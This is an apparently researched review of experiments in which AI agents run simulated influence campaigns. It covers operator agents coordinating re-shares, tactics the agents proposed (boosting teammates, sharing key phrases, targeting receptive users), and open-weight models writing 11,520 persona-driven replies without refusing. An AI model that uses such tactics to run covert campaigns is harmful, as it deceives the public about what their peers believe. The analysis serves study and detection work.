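# AI agents running influence operations: what simulated and purpose-built platforms have shown, and how far that reaches to real ones

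## Influence operations, AI agents and what a demonstration can show

An influence operation is an organised campaign that tries to shift public opinion while hiding who runs it or how its participants coordinate. Governments, politicians and commercial firms run such campaigns, and some of the firms sell them as a service. Facebook said in its 2021 *Threat Report* that it had found and removed more than 150 covert operations, foreign and domestic, since 2017.

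For most of that time, people did the work, with some help from simple software. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether groups of AI agents could do it instead. They build imitation social networks, fill them with accounts run by AI models and let some of them campaign. The agents have coordinated, written their own posts and, in one case, carried a campaign from planning to evaluation. How much of this would carry over to a real platform depends heavily on how each test was set up.

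Concealment is essential to the definition because coordination alone is ordinary. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised a mass reservation of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away, leaving an embarrassing number of empty seats. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. The company prohibits "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* defines as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. Platforms can judge the same operation differently. Google and Twitter both labelled Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against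 the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit considered it poor, one-sided content that broke none of its rules.

### How people ran them before AI

The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg was the best-known troll farm, an office of people paid to post under false identities. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 report on Russia's use of social media describes how it worked, drawing on press interviews, leaked documents and an indictment. In 2015 the agency had around 400 employees on 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts each shift. Staff received each day's themes in writing, along with the conclusions their comments should reach. They mostly wrote about cakes and music, so that the occasional political post would seem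 to come from an ordinary person. Managers tracked page views and clicks, and penalised anyone they caught recycling old posts.

This was slow and fairly expensive, and running more personas meant hiring more staff. According to leaked documents from 2014, each worker had a target of ten Twitter accounts and 50 tweets a day. Salaries ran from about $700 to $1,000 a month.

Scripted bots, which are accounts that a program operates by fixed rules, avoid the cost of paying people to post. One controller can make a large group of them post or repost almost simultaneously. Of the automated accounts tweeting about the 2016 US election, Twitter's security staff linked more than 50,000 to Russia. Bots of this generation repeated themselves and could barely hold a conversation, so they served mainly to make other people's messages look popular.

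In synchronised posting, many accounts, run by people or programs, publish or repost the same thing at nearly the same time, in the hope that users and the platform's ranking software will mistake it for a surge of interest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that regularly posted very similar videos within minutes of each other.

The pattern is easy to measure, which is a problem for the operator. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco and colleagues looked for groups of Twitter accounts that kept retweeting the same posts, and for groups that acted at the same moments. The largest group in one day's data had 404 accounts, all using a single app to tweet in favor of stricter gun laws. Such timing is good evidence of coordination, but it cannot show whether the people behind the accounts were lying about who they were.

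### The 2016 baseline

The best evidence on what all this labour achieved concerns the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. A polling firm questioned them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts that respondents followed, and used Twitter's own list to help identify the Russian ones. They could then compare how each person's views changed with how much Russian material was in that person's feed.

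Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million US users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% of users for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to back Donald Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the final month, the average respondent's feed held about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

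Eady and colleagues detected no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting. One of their voting measures also counted people who moved to a third party or stayed at home. For the vote itself, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

That finding does not establish that the operation failed. An "exposure" here is a post that could have appeared in someone's feed, and nobody knows which posts people read. The data are observational and cover only Twitter. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked.

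Still, it is a useful baseline, because anyone who expects AI agents to outdo a troll farm needs to explain which of these obstacles the agents would remove. Having AI write the posts eliminates the wage bill, but by itself it doesn't solve the problems of an audience that already agrees and a hundred or so competing posts a day.

### Agents and the places where researchers test them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to memory and tools, so that it can also choose and carry out actions. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built each agent from a persona (a description of who the account is supposed to be), a memory of past interactions, and a procedure by which the model chooses whether to post, comment, repost or follow. This procedure is the main difference between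 an agent and a scripted bot. A bot's programmer fixes its behaviour in advance, whereas an agent's next action depends on what is in its feed and how its earlier posts fared. In these experiments, an *operator agent* has the task of advancing the campaign, and a *simulated user* stands in for an ordinary member of the public.

A simulated platform is software that imitates a social network's accounts, feeds and follows, with no real members of the public on it. It usually runs in steps. At each step, a recommender system shows the agents a selection of posts, the agents act, and the software updates the follows, comments and reposts. Researchers can record everything that happens, and they can run the same population again without the campaign to see how far opinions would have drifted anyway. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran such a platform with up to 100,000 simulated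 users. However, the public's reactions come from models and rules that the researchers chose, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

A purpose-built platform is a working social network built for an experiment, a contest or use by AI agents. It runs in real time, and people may direct some of the accounts, which adds human behaviour that a simulation can only imitate but makes the results harder to interpret. When an account posts something clever, an observer may be unable to tell whether the agent came up with it or followed its owner's instructions. Such a network may also lack the general public or the moderators of a large commercial one.

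### What counts as an AI swarm

Much of the discussion of agent-run campaigns uses the word "swarm", and the definition that matters most comes from an article that appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories, so an account can remain the same character for months.
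- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
- They operate with minimal human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Each of these addresses a weakness of the older methods. Bots were easy to spot because they repeated themselves, and troll farms needed a person for every few personas. Schroeder and colleagues think a single adversary could operate thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and run the campaign around the clock. They are most concerned about false consensus. People take cues from what their peers seem to believe, and a crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. A hundred accounts that appear to be strangers but belong to one campaign would mislead people about what their peers believe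 and make the crowd's judgement less reliable.

The article is a forecast and a policy argument. Schroeder and colleagues ran no experiment, and they call the harms "conditional claims", meaning the harms may occur where ranking systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messaging. They also name trends that could reduce the harm, such as a move to smaller communities and greater reliance on verified news outlets. Much of the article proposes remedies: continuous detection with public audits, stronger checks on the origin of accounts, and a shared observatory for evidence. They also recommend using simulation to test detectors against swarms before real ones arrive. Three of the authors later worked on IO Factory.

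Schroeder and colleagues' argument is most open to doubt in its reading of 2016. They take the Russian campaign as an illustration of the limits of human labour, namely its cost, its slow pace and its slowness to learn from results, though they do not say that technical shortcomings alone explain the outcome. AI plausibly eases all of those limits, but that would not necessarily carry messages to people who do not already agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect that AI would do this too, because agents could map communities and tailor their appeals to each one, and they cite laboratory work in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. But participants in a laboratory have agreed to sit down and read, while a campaign on a social network first has to get people's attention.

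By October 2026, some of the same researchers had defined the terms more precisely. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI-assisted content production, coordinated synthetic personas, adaptive multi-agent campaigns and, at the speculative upper end, swarms that revise their own goals. As an example of content production, which does not require a swarm, they cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detected loss of credibility among survey readers. They see no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although investigators did report agent-run operations on real platforms during 2026. They expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and models supplying volume, translation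 and variation.

### Six questions for any demonstration

"Minimal human oversight" has no agreed threshold, and neither do most of the other properties. Asking exactly what happened in each demonstration is therefore more informative than asking whether it has those properties. Six questions cover most of what happened, and the 2016 campaign provides an example with answers to all six.

| Question | The Internet Research Agency on Twitter, 2016 |
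|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The agency's leadership, at the Kremlin's behest |
| Who chose each action? | Paid staff, within daily themes and quotas |
| How long did it run? | Years; Eady and colleagues measured the eight months before the vote |
| On what platform? | A live one, alongside activity on Facebook, Instagram and others |
| Before what audience? | Real users, with exposure concentrated among strong Republicans |
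| Against what opposition? | Far more posts from news media and politicians; platforms took down the known accounts in autumn 2017, about a year after the vote |

Autonomy is the share of a campaign's decisions that agents make without a person. It can be high for individual posts and zero for the campaign's overall aim, so the questions about goals and actions are separate. Opposition covers rival messages, users who argue back or report an account, and platform staff who look for coordinated groups and delete them.

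The same behaviour can be evidence that agents chose their own actions and also make them easier to detect. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, operator agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated their reposts of the same material more closely, with no person telling them to. Pacheco and colleagues used shared reposts to identify coordinated accounts on the real Twitter. Platform staff looking for this pattern might have deleted the agents' accounts.

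## How agents with a shared goal begin to coordinate

In a study presented at the Web Conference in April 2026, Orlando and colleagues simulated operator agents to measure how closely they worked together when they shared only a goal, and how much more closely when they also knew their teammates or could discuss tactics. Most of the clustering appeared with the goal alone. Knowing the teammates added to it, and discussion added more on some measures than on others.

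### Ten operators among forty users

The simulated platform imitated X and had 50 accounts. Ten belonged to operator agents, which had to promote a fictitious political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag that no other account knew at the start. The other 40 belonged to simulated users, whose profiles came from real Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half of these simulated users sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it. All the agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

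Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, the recommender system showed each agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of the rest. Orlando and colleagues ran three conditions, ten times each, and changed only what the operators knew:

- With the *goal only*, each operator knew that it belonged to an orchestrated campaign and what the campaign was promoting, but not which other accounts were part of it.
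- With *teammates named*, each operator also had a list of the other nine and an instruction to coordinate with them.
- With *group discussion*, the operators also met in private every five rounds. They received a summary of how their recent posts had performed, and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent, which never posted in public, counted how many operators had suggested each tactic and sent the five most popular back to the group.

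### Whom the operators re-shared

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Group discussion | Simulated users, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – |
| Share of operators' comments that went to fellow operators | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Reciprocity (how far links ran both ways) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39 to 0.41 |
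| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

These published figures are very similar to those in an earlier version, which Orlando and colleagues released in October 2025 after three runs per condition. The earlier figures were 0.82, 0.96 and 0.94 for re-shares to fellow operators; 0.74, 0.89 and 0.89 for density; and 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35 for overlap.

The most surprising result is that 83% of the operators' re-shares were of teammates' posts, although no operator knew who its teammates were. Each operator could re-share posts from 49 other accounts, nine of which were operators. If it had re-shared without regard to the author, about 18% of its re-shares would have been of teammates' posts. If it had re-shared only accounts on its own side, which were the nine operators and 20 sympathetic users, the share would still have been only about 31%.

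The operators probably found each other through their posts, which promoted the candidate and carried a hashtag that nobody else used at first. An agent looking for material that served its goal would mostly have come across its teammates' posts, so the operators could end up re-sharing each other without any plan to do so. The 18% is also based on the assumption that all accounts post equally often, and the operators may well have posted more because they had a campaign to run.

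Telling agents who their teammates were raised the figure to 96%, and group discussion left it about the same. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces coordination nearly as strong as discussing strategy with them, but at 96% there was hardly any room for discussion to raise the figure further.

Density, the fraction of possible links that exist, has the same problem. A link means that one operator commented on or re-shared another's post. Ten operators can form 90 one-way links, so a density of 0.75 means about 68 links and 0.90 means 81. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have become saturated. The comparison with simulated users is also a little unfair, because each of them had 39 possible partners in its own group, so the same amount of activity fills a smaller fraction of the possible links.

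### Measuring overlap

Overlap compares the posts that two accounts re-shared, regardless of who wrote them. It is the more useful measure for detecting a campaign because it resembles Pacheco and colleagues' method.

Suppose that operator A re-shares posts 1 and 2, and operator B re-shares posts 2 and 3. If all posts count equally, the overlap is the number of posts in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

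1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

Two accounts with identical lists score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

Orlando and colleagues also gave more weight to posts that few accounts re-shared, because two people who re-share the same obscure post are more likely to be connected than two who re-share the same viral video. Suppose one account re-shares posts 1 and 2, another re-shares posts 2 and 3, and popular posts have a weight of 1 and obscure posts a weight of 2. If post 2 is popular and the other two are obscure, the overlap is (1 × 1) / (√5 × √5), or 0.2. If post 2 is obscure and the other two are popular, the overlap is (2 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8.

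With equal weights, an overlap of 0.27 would mean that two operators who had each re-shared 100 posts had 27 of them in common. Two simulated users would have 11 in common. So the operators stood out from ordinary accounts even when they knew only their shared goal, and they stood out more as they learned more about each other. Orlando and colleagues call the re-sharing "synchronized", but the measure ignores time, so two operators who re-shared the same post 30 rounds apart would score the same as two who did so in the same round.

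Measuring overlap also leads to a different conclusion about whether discussion matters. Overlap rose by 0.08 between the first condition and the third. Naming the teammates accounts for only 0.03 of that, and the rest came with the discussions. Orlando and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but they ran the tests across pairs of agents. Ten operators make 45 pairs in each run, and many of those pairs share a member, so they are not independent and the result looks more certain than it is.

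A larger simulation helps here because it was far from saturation. It had 100 operators and 400 simulated users and ran for 300 rounds, but each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in any round, or about 12 turns in total. Density was therefore only 0.028 with the goal alone, 0.044 with teammates named and 0.048 with group discussion. Overlap in the same three conditions was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40.

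As in the smaller runs, naming the teammates produced most of the increase in links but only about a third of the increase in overlap. A list of names was enough to get operators to support each other, while discussion did more to get them to push the same posts. Orlando and colleagues give a single figure per condition for this larger simulation and don't indicate how much it would vary from run to run, so the small gap between 0.044 and 0.048 means little.

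### What reached the simulated users

The effects on the audience were smaller and less certain. The campaign hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when operators were given only the goal, 47% when they were told who their teammates were, and 54% when they held group discussions. These percentages include the operators' own posts, so part of the rise may come from operators using their hashtag more. The 42% figure also has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs, which is larger than the 12-point difference between the first and last conditions.

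The hashtag percentages and their standard deviations are identical in the October 2025 version, which had three runs per condition, and the published version, which had ten. The averages for engagement and audience diversity are also identical, so these results may still rest on three runs.

In the earlier version, Orlando and colleagues report that over 80% of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten operator posts, while opponents needed many more. The number of exposures needed did not differ significantly between conditions. Orlando and colleagues add that using the hashtag does not imply agreement with the campaign, since an opponent might use it to argue back.

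Operators' posts also spread slightly further. The average cascade, meaning a post and all the re-shares and comments that descend from it, grew from 3.74 posts with the goal only to 4.22 with teammates named and 4.37 with group discussion. This total includes operators' own re-shares, so it partly measures how much they boosted each other. Re-shares by simulated users are a cleaner measure, and they rose from an average of 0.75 per operator post to 1.02 and then 1.19. Comments from simulated users stayed at about one for every three posts throughout.

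Better coordination brought the operators more re-shares but did not broaden their audience. Orlando and colleagues scored how evenly each operator's interactions were spread across simulated users. A higher score means a more even spread, and a score near zero means that a few users account for nearly all the interactions. The scores were 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613, with no significant difference between them. The gain is modest for a campaign, given how narrow the audience for the Russian posts was in 2016.

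Even these modest gains came in a favourable setting. One account in five was an operator, far more than on a real network, and no moderator removed any of them. Orlando and colleagues say their results compare the three conditions and do not estimate real-world impact. They tested only one hashtag and used one model for the main experiments. When they tried three smaller models, the agents often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the context, so the coordination seems to depend on a reasonably capable model.

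### How much of this was emergent

In both conditions with named teammates, Orlando and colleagues instructed each operator to coordinate actively with the accounts on its list, and described coordination as "not optional". These instructions, reproduced in the paper's appendix, are hard to reconcile with its claims that the coordination was "emergent" and that none of the conditions gave agents "explicit coordination guidelines".

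The experiment behind the paper's best-known finding shows that agents support their teammates when they have a list of them and an instruction to do so. The agents received the names and the order to coordinate together, so the results don't establish which made the difference. A fourth condition, with the names but without the order, would have separated the two effects.

The University of Southern California's announcement of the study, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), goes further than that. It attributes the effect to "simply telling the bots who their teammates were" and quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that even simple agents can coordinate "without human control". That is true in the sense that no person picked the posts or approved the re-shares, but people had written the instruction to coordinate.

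It is also unclear how many of the decisions the agents made. According to the main text, they chose their own actions. But according to the appendix of the October 2025 version, a random number generator "governed action selection" and the model wrote the content to go with each action. The published appendix says only that a "probabilistic threshold of 0.5" determined the actions. The software came from Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, says that the model chooses their agents' actions without any probabilistic rule. Either Orlando and colleagues changed this part of the design or one of the descriptions is wrong.

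One plausible reading is that chance decided whether an agent re-shared anything in a given round, and the model chose which post. In that case, whom the agents re-shared reflects their judgement, but how often they did so does not. The main comparison would still hold, because the same random rule applied in all three conditions and so cannot explain the rise from 83% to 96%.

The agents' explanations of their own behaviour would be weaker evidence, though. One operator wrote that it wanted to re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it, and Orlando and colleagues treat such remarks as evidence that the agents learned from each other. If a random draw had already determined that the operator would re-share something, its reasoning can only explain why it chose that post.

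Some of the confusion comes from the word "emergent". In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) call coordination emergent only when it spreads through a whole population from purely local interactions, with no central institution steering it. They accept that researchers often use the word more loosely, including for groups that are explicitly rewarded for universal agreement or whose members receive reports on the group's state. But they argue that, strictly speaking, such designs cannot test whether coordination arises from local incentives alone.

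By this standard, the group-discussion condition does not qualify, since it had both performance reports and a central agent that compiled the strategy. The named-teammates condition does not qualify either, because it included an order to coordinate. The goal-only condition comes closest, but its operators still began with the same aim and knew they were part of an orchestrated campaign. The best evidence for emergence in this study is therefore the 83%, which can be explained simply by ten accounts looking for posts about the same candidate.

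### Conventions that nobody asked for

The strict definition comes from a dispute over another experiment, which fits it better. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Its instructions mentioned only one other player, so it had no reason to think it belonged to a group. Nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

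At first the agents rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter became more common, until every agent used it. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. The bias developed as the agents accumulated different histories of successes and failures.

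The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always used a different letter. The proportion of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in place. The 2% figure may not apply to influence operations, because it comes from a game in which agents earn points by matching whomever they meet, and people on a social network are under no such pressure to agree with a stranger.

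Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have already learned how the game goes, since their training data probably includes the large social science literature on coordination games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Agents that agree on a letter may therefore be reproducing a result from their training data, and an observer could not distinguish this from emergent coordination.

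Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models identified a different game from the one they were in. When asked, all the models they tested answered as if they faced a single opponent. Repeating the first successful letter is the right strategy against one opponent, but in a population it would stop everyone from agreeing, because different pairs would settle on different letters. A memorised result also would not explain why a small minority can overturn a convention, or why groups running on one of the models sometimes abandoned a convention unprompted.

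I can't settle the general question from this exchange, but I find the reply convincing on the narrower point that the agents responded to what happened in the game.

 

The objection applies more strongly to Orlando and colleagues' operators. Journalists, governments and researchers have described troll farm tactics in detail, and the operators' instructions described them as state-sponsored participants in an influence campaign. In their private discussions, the operators repeatedly raised the same five ideas: boost posts that are doing well, keep the message consistent, approach receptive users, promote each other and share key phrases. Orlando and colleagues note that these closely mirror real operations, but we would expect a model trained on accounts of those operations to produce such a list.

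It makes little difference to a platform facing a campaign whether the agents invented a tactic or remembered it. The distinction matters more for predicting future campaigns, because investigators already know the remembered tactics and have tools to detect some of them.

### How large a group can agree

Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms of thousands of personas. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) looked for the group size at which agents can no longer agree. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, labelled with letters and split evenly across the group. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and picked its own again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

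Most of the models tended to follow the majority, and a single formula describes how strongly. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then approximately

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures the pull of the majority. When β is 0, the agent is tossing a coin. With a 60–40 split, an agent with a β of 0.5 joins the majority 55% of the time, and an agent with a β of 2 does so 69% of the time. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

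Whether a group becomes unanimous depends on the number of agents, N, and on β, the strength of the pull toward the majority. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1, a majority forms but some agents keep dissenting. The group becomes unanimous quickly only when β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger pull, but for most models the measured pull weakens as the group grows. Beyond the size at which the measured pull only just meets this threshold, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

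De Marzo and colleagues estimate that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*, puts the human equivalent at 150 to 200 people. All four models date from 2024. The limit tended to rise with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so current models, which these estimates do not cover, may well have higher limits.

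The limits of 30 and 80 agents don't cap the size of an influence operation, because they apply to unanimity, which a campaign doesn't need. A β of 1.5 is too weak to make 30 agents unanimous, but the formula still predicts that about 93% of a large group will take the same side. Operator agents also receive their goal from whoever runs the campaign, so they don't need to arrive at one by watching each other. In Orlando and colleagues' larger simulation, 100 operators running on a later version of Llama coordinated measurably, although the group was more than three times the estimated limit for Llama 3 70B.

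Agreement among 1,000 agents does not show that they could run a campaign. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Choosing between two letters does not require agents to divide up work, keep track of what others know, or resist a majority that is wrong.

Group size can affect what agents agree on as well as whether they agree. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the naming game again, with pairs of words instead of letters. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations far larger than they could run directly. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until the same word won every time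 the group reached agreement. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Groups did not always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. Agents running on Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Testing only a group of five would have led to the wrong prediction for a group of six.

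## How varied the agents' content is

Schroeder and colleagues' definition of an AI swarm includes agents that vary their tone and content while pursuing the same goal. If agents can do this, their campaigns will be harder to recognise than a thousand bots repeating a slogan. Experiments so far provide limited evidence that they can. In Orlando and colleagues' study of coordination, the operators' posts were much more alike than those of the simulated users around them.

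"Variety" can refer to several things, and a campaign might have one kind without the others:

- *Wording*: accounts use different words and sentences.
- *Persona and tone*: accounts come across as different people, such as an angry student and a patient retired nurse.
- *Argument*: accounts give different reasons for the same conclusion.
- *Timing*: accounts post at irregular times, as unconnected people would.

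### Measuring how alike two posts are

The simplest method is to count shared words, but it misses a lot. Here are two invented posts about a candidate called Rivera:

- "Rivera will fix our roads. Vote Rivera!"
- "Tired of potholes? Only one candidate has a plan to repair these streets."

They have no words in common, so a word count gives a similarity of zero, although the message is the same.

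Sentence embeddings deal with this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the same calculation that Orlando and colleagues used for overlap in re-shares. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it gives

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (√25 × √25) = 0.96

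A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other. The two Rivera posts would probably score fairly high. A post saying "Rivera will wreck our roads" might also score high against either of them, because embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its stance. A high score therefore indicates that two posts share a topic and probably make a similar point, but it is weak evidence that they share a voice or a line of argument.

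### One message from ten operators

Orlando and colleagues used the embedding model Sentence-BERT to measure how similar the operators' original posts were to each other. In the October 2025 version of their study, the average similarity was 0.89 when operators had only a goal, 0.90 when they also knew their teammates, and 0.91 when they held group discussions. The simulated users' posts averaged 0.62, 0.63 and 0.61 in the same three conditions.

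The operators kept closely to one message, and tighter coordination did not make their content more varied. Orlando and colleagues go further and describe a "progressive homogenization" of narratives, but the rise from 0.89 to 0.91 is small next to the reported standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07, and its statistical significance again depends on treating pairs as independent when they aren't. The gap of almost 0.3 between operators and simulated users is much harder to dismiss.

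The operators' tone towards each other also varied with the setup. A classifier scored how positive their comments to teammates were, and the average rose from 0.68 when they were given only the goal to 0.79 when teammates were named and 0.83 with group discussion. Simulated users' scores stayed between 0.62 and 0.64. The warmer tone makes the ten operator accounts look less like strangers, though these averages don't show how much tone differed from one operator to the next.

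### Topic, instructions or model

Much of the gap probably arises because Orlando and colleagues compared ten operators who all promoted the same candidate with 40 simulated users who had no such task, half of whom opposed the campaign. Posts by ten human volunteers for the same candidate would also resemble each other more than posts by 40 people arguing about politics. Orlando and colleagues don't report how the operators compare with the 20 sympathetic users alone or with a set of accounts that each promoted the candidate independently, either of which would have been a closer comparison.

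The paper acknowledges that running every agent on a single model could bias the agents' language. That alone can't explain why the agents' posts varied less than the simulated users' posts, because the simulated users ran on the same model. More likely, the agents wrote nearly identical posts because they shared a model and had nearly identical instructions, while the simulated users' individual profiles made their posts more varied.

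Using several models might not make a campaign's content much more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models by having each answer the same open-ended prompts 50 times. For each prompt, it picked out groups of the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. Each group came from about eight models on average, whereas it would have come from only one if every model had its own distinctive answers. The models often expressed the same core ideas in different words.

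Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this overstates the problem. Their reanalysis contradicts the original study's best-known example, that models asked for a metaphor about time produced only two clusters of answers. They also object to the study's baseline, which was answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to different questions do, which accounts for much of the measured sameness, but not all of it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, but they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

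The objection about baselines also applies to Orlando and colleagues' comparison, in which operators shared a brief and simulated users did not. The operators also had reasons to repeat themselves. They proposed shared key phrases as one of their tactics, and one operator that knew its teammates explained that it was repeating a message similar to one that had already gained engagement. The Internet Research Agency penalized recycled posts, but Orlando and colleagues mention no such penalty. The 0.9 is therefore good evidence of what agents do when they share instructions to push one message, but weak evidence of how much they could vary it if told to.

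### Whether personas hold

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models can keep to an assigned character. It used four models small enough to run on consumer hardware: Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. The first three are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without their makers' supervision.

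Olejnik wrote eight personas that combined a political position with a style and a tone, such as "far right, aggressive, sarcastic". The models replied in character to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Each persona replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies, with no refusals.

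A language model acting as a judge scored each reply's style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the persona. The average of the three scores is the reply's "persona fidelity". When the judge saw only the persona and the reply, the four models averaged between 4.05 and 4.39. The differences between models were small and not statistically significant, while some personas scored noticeably higher than others. Olejnik concludes that persona design matters more than the choice of model.

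These scores are hard to interpret because no person checked them. The judge was Qwen3, one of the four models under test, although it doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest average. More seriously, the judge's instructions included what it should find. In one example in the paper's appendix, a far-right, sarcastic persona replied to a post about whether the chicken or the egg came first. The judge described the subject as neutral but gave the reply 5 out of 5 for far-right politics, largely because it was scornful. If a sneering tone raises the score for politics, the three scores are not really separate measurements. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the randomness turned off and got almost the same numbers, so the judge is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong.

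Olejnik also had the judge score each reply a second time with the conversation in view, to see whether the persona still seemed convincing in context. On average this made little difference, but the average hides a lot:

| Persona | Change in score, reply to the post | Change in score, reply to the winning comment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, empathetic, motivational | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Far left, aggressive, condescending | +0.08 | +0.15 |
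| Far right, aggressive, sarcastic | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Moderate, formal, condescending | −0.47 | −0.43 |
| Right, empathetic, sarcastic | −0.59 | −0.46 |

Olejnik takes this to mean that sarcastic and condescending voices are hard to maintain. But the two aggressive personas were also sarcastic or condescending, and their voices were maintained well. The problem may be personas with conflicting traits, since it is difficult to be both empathetic and sarcastic in 300 characters. Olejnik included some mismatched combinations on purpose.

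Disagreement made the political personas' replies more extreme. When the far-left and far-right personas replied to the original post, the judge labelled between 42% and 64% of their replies as extreme, depending on the model. When they replied to the winning comment, it labelled between 69% and 85% as extreme.

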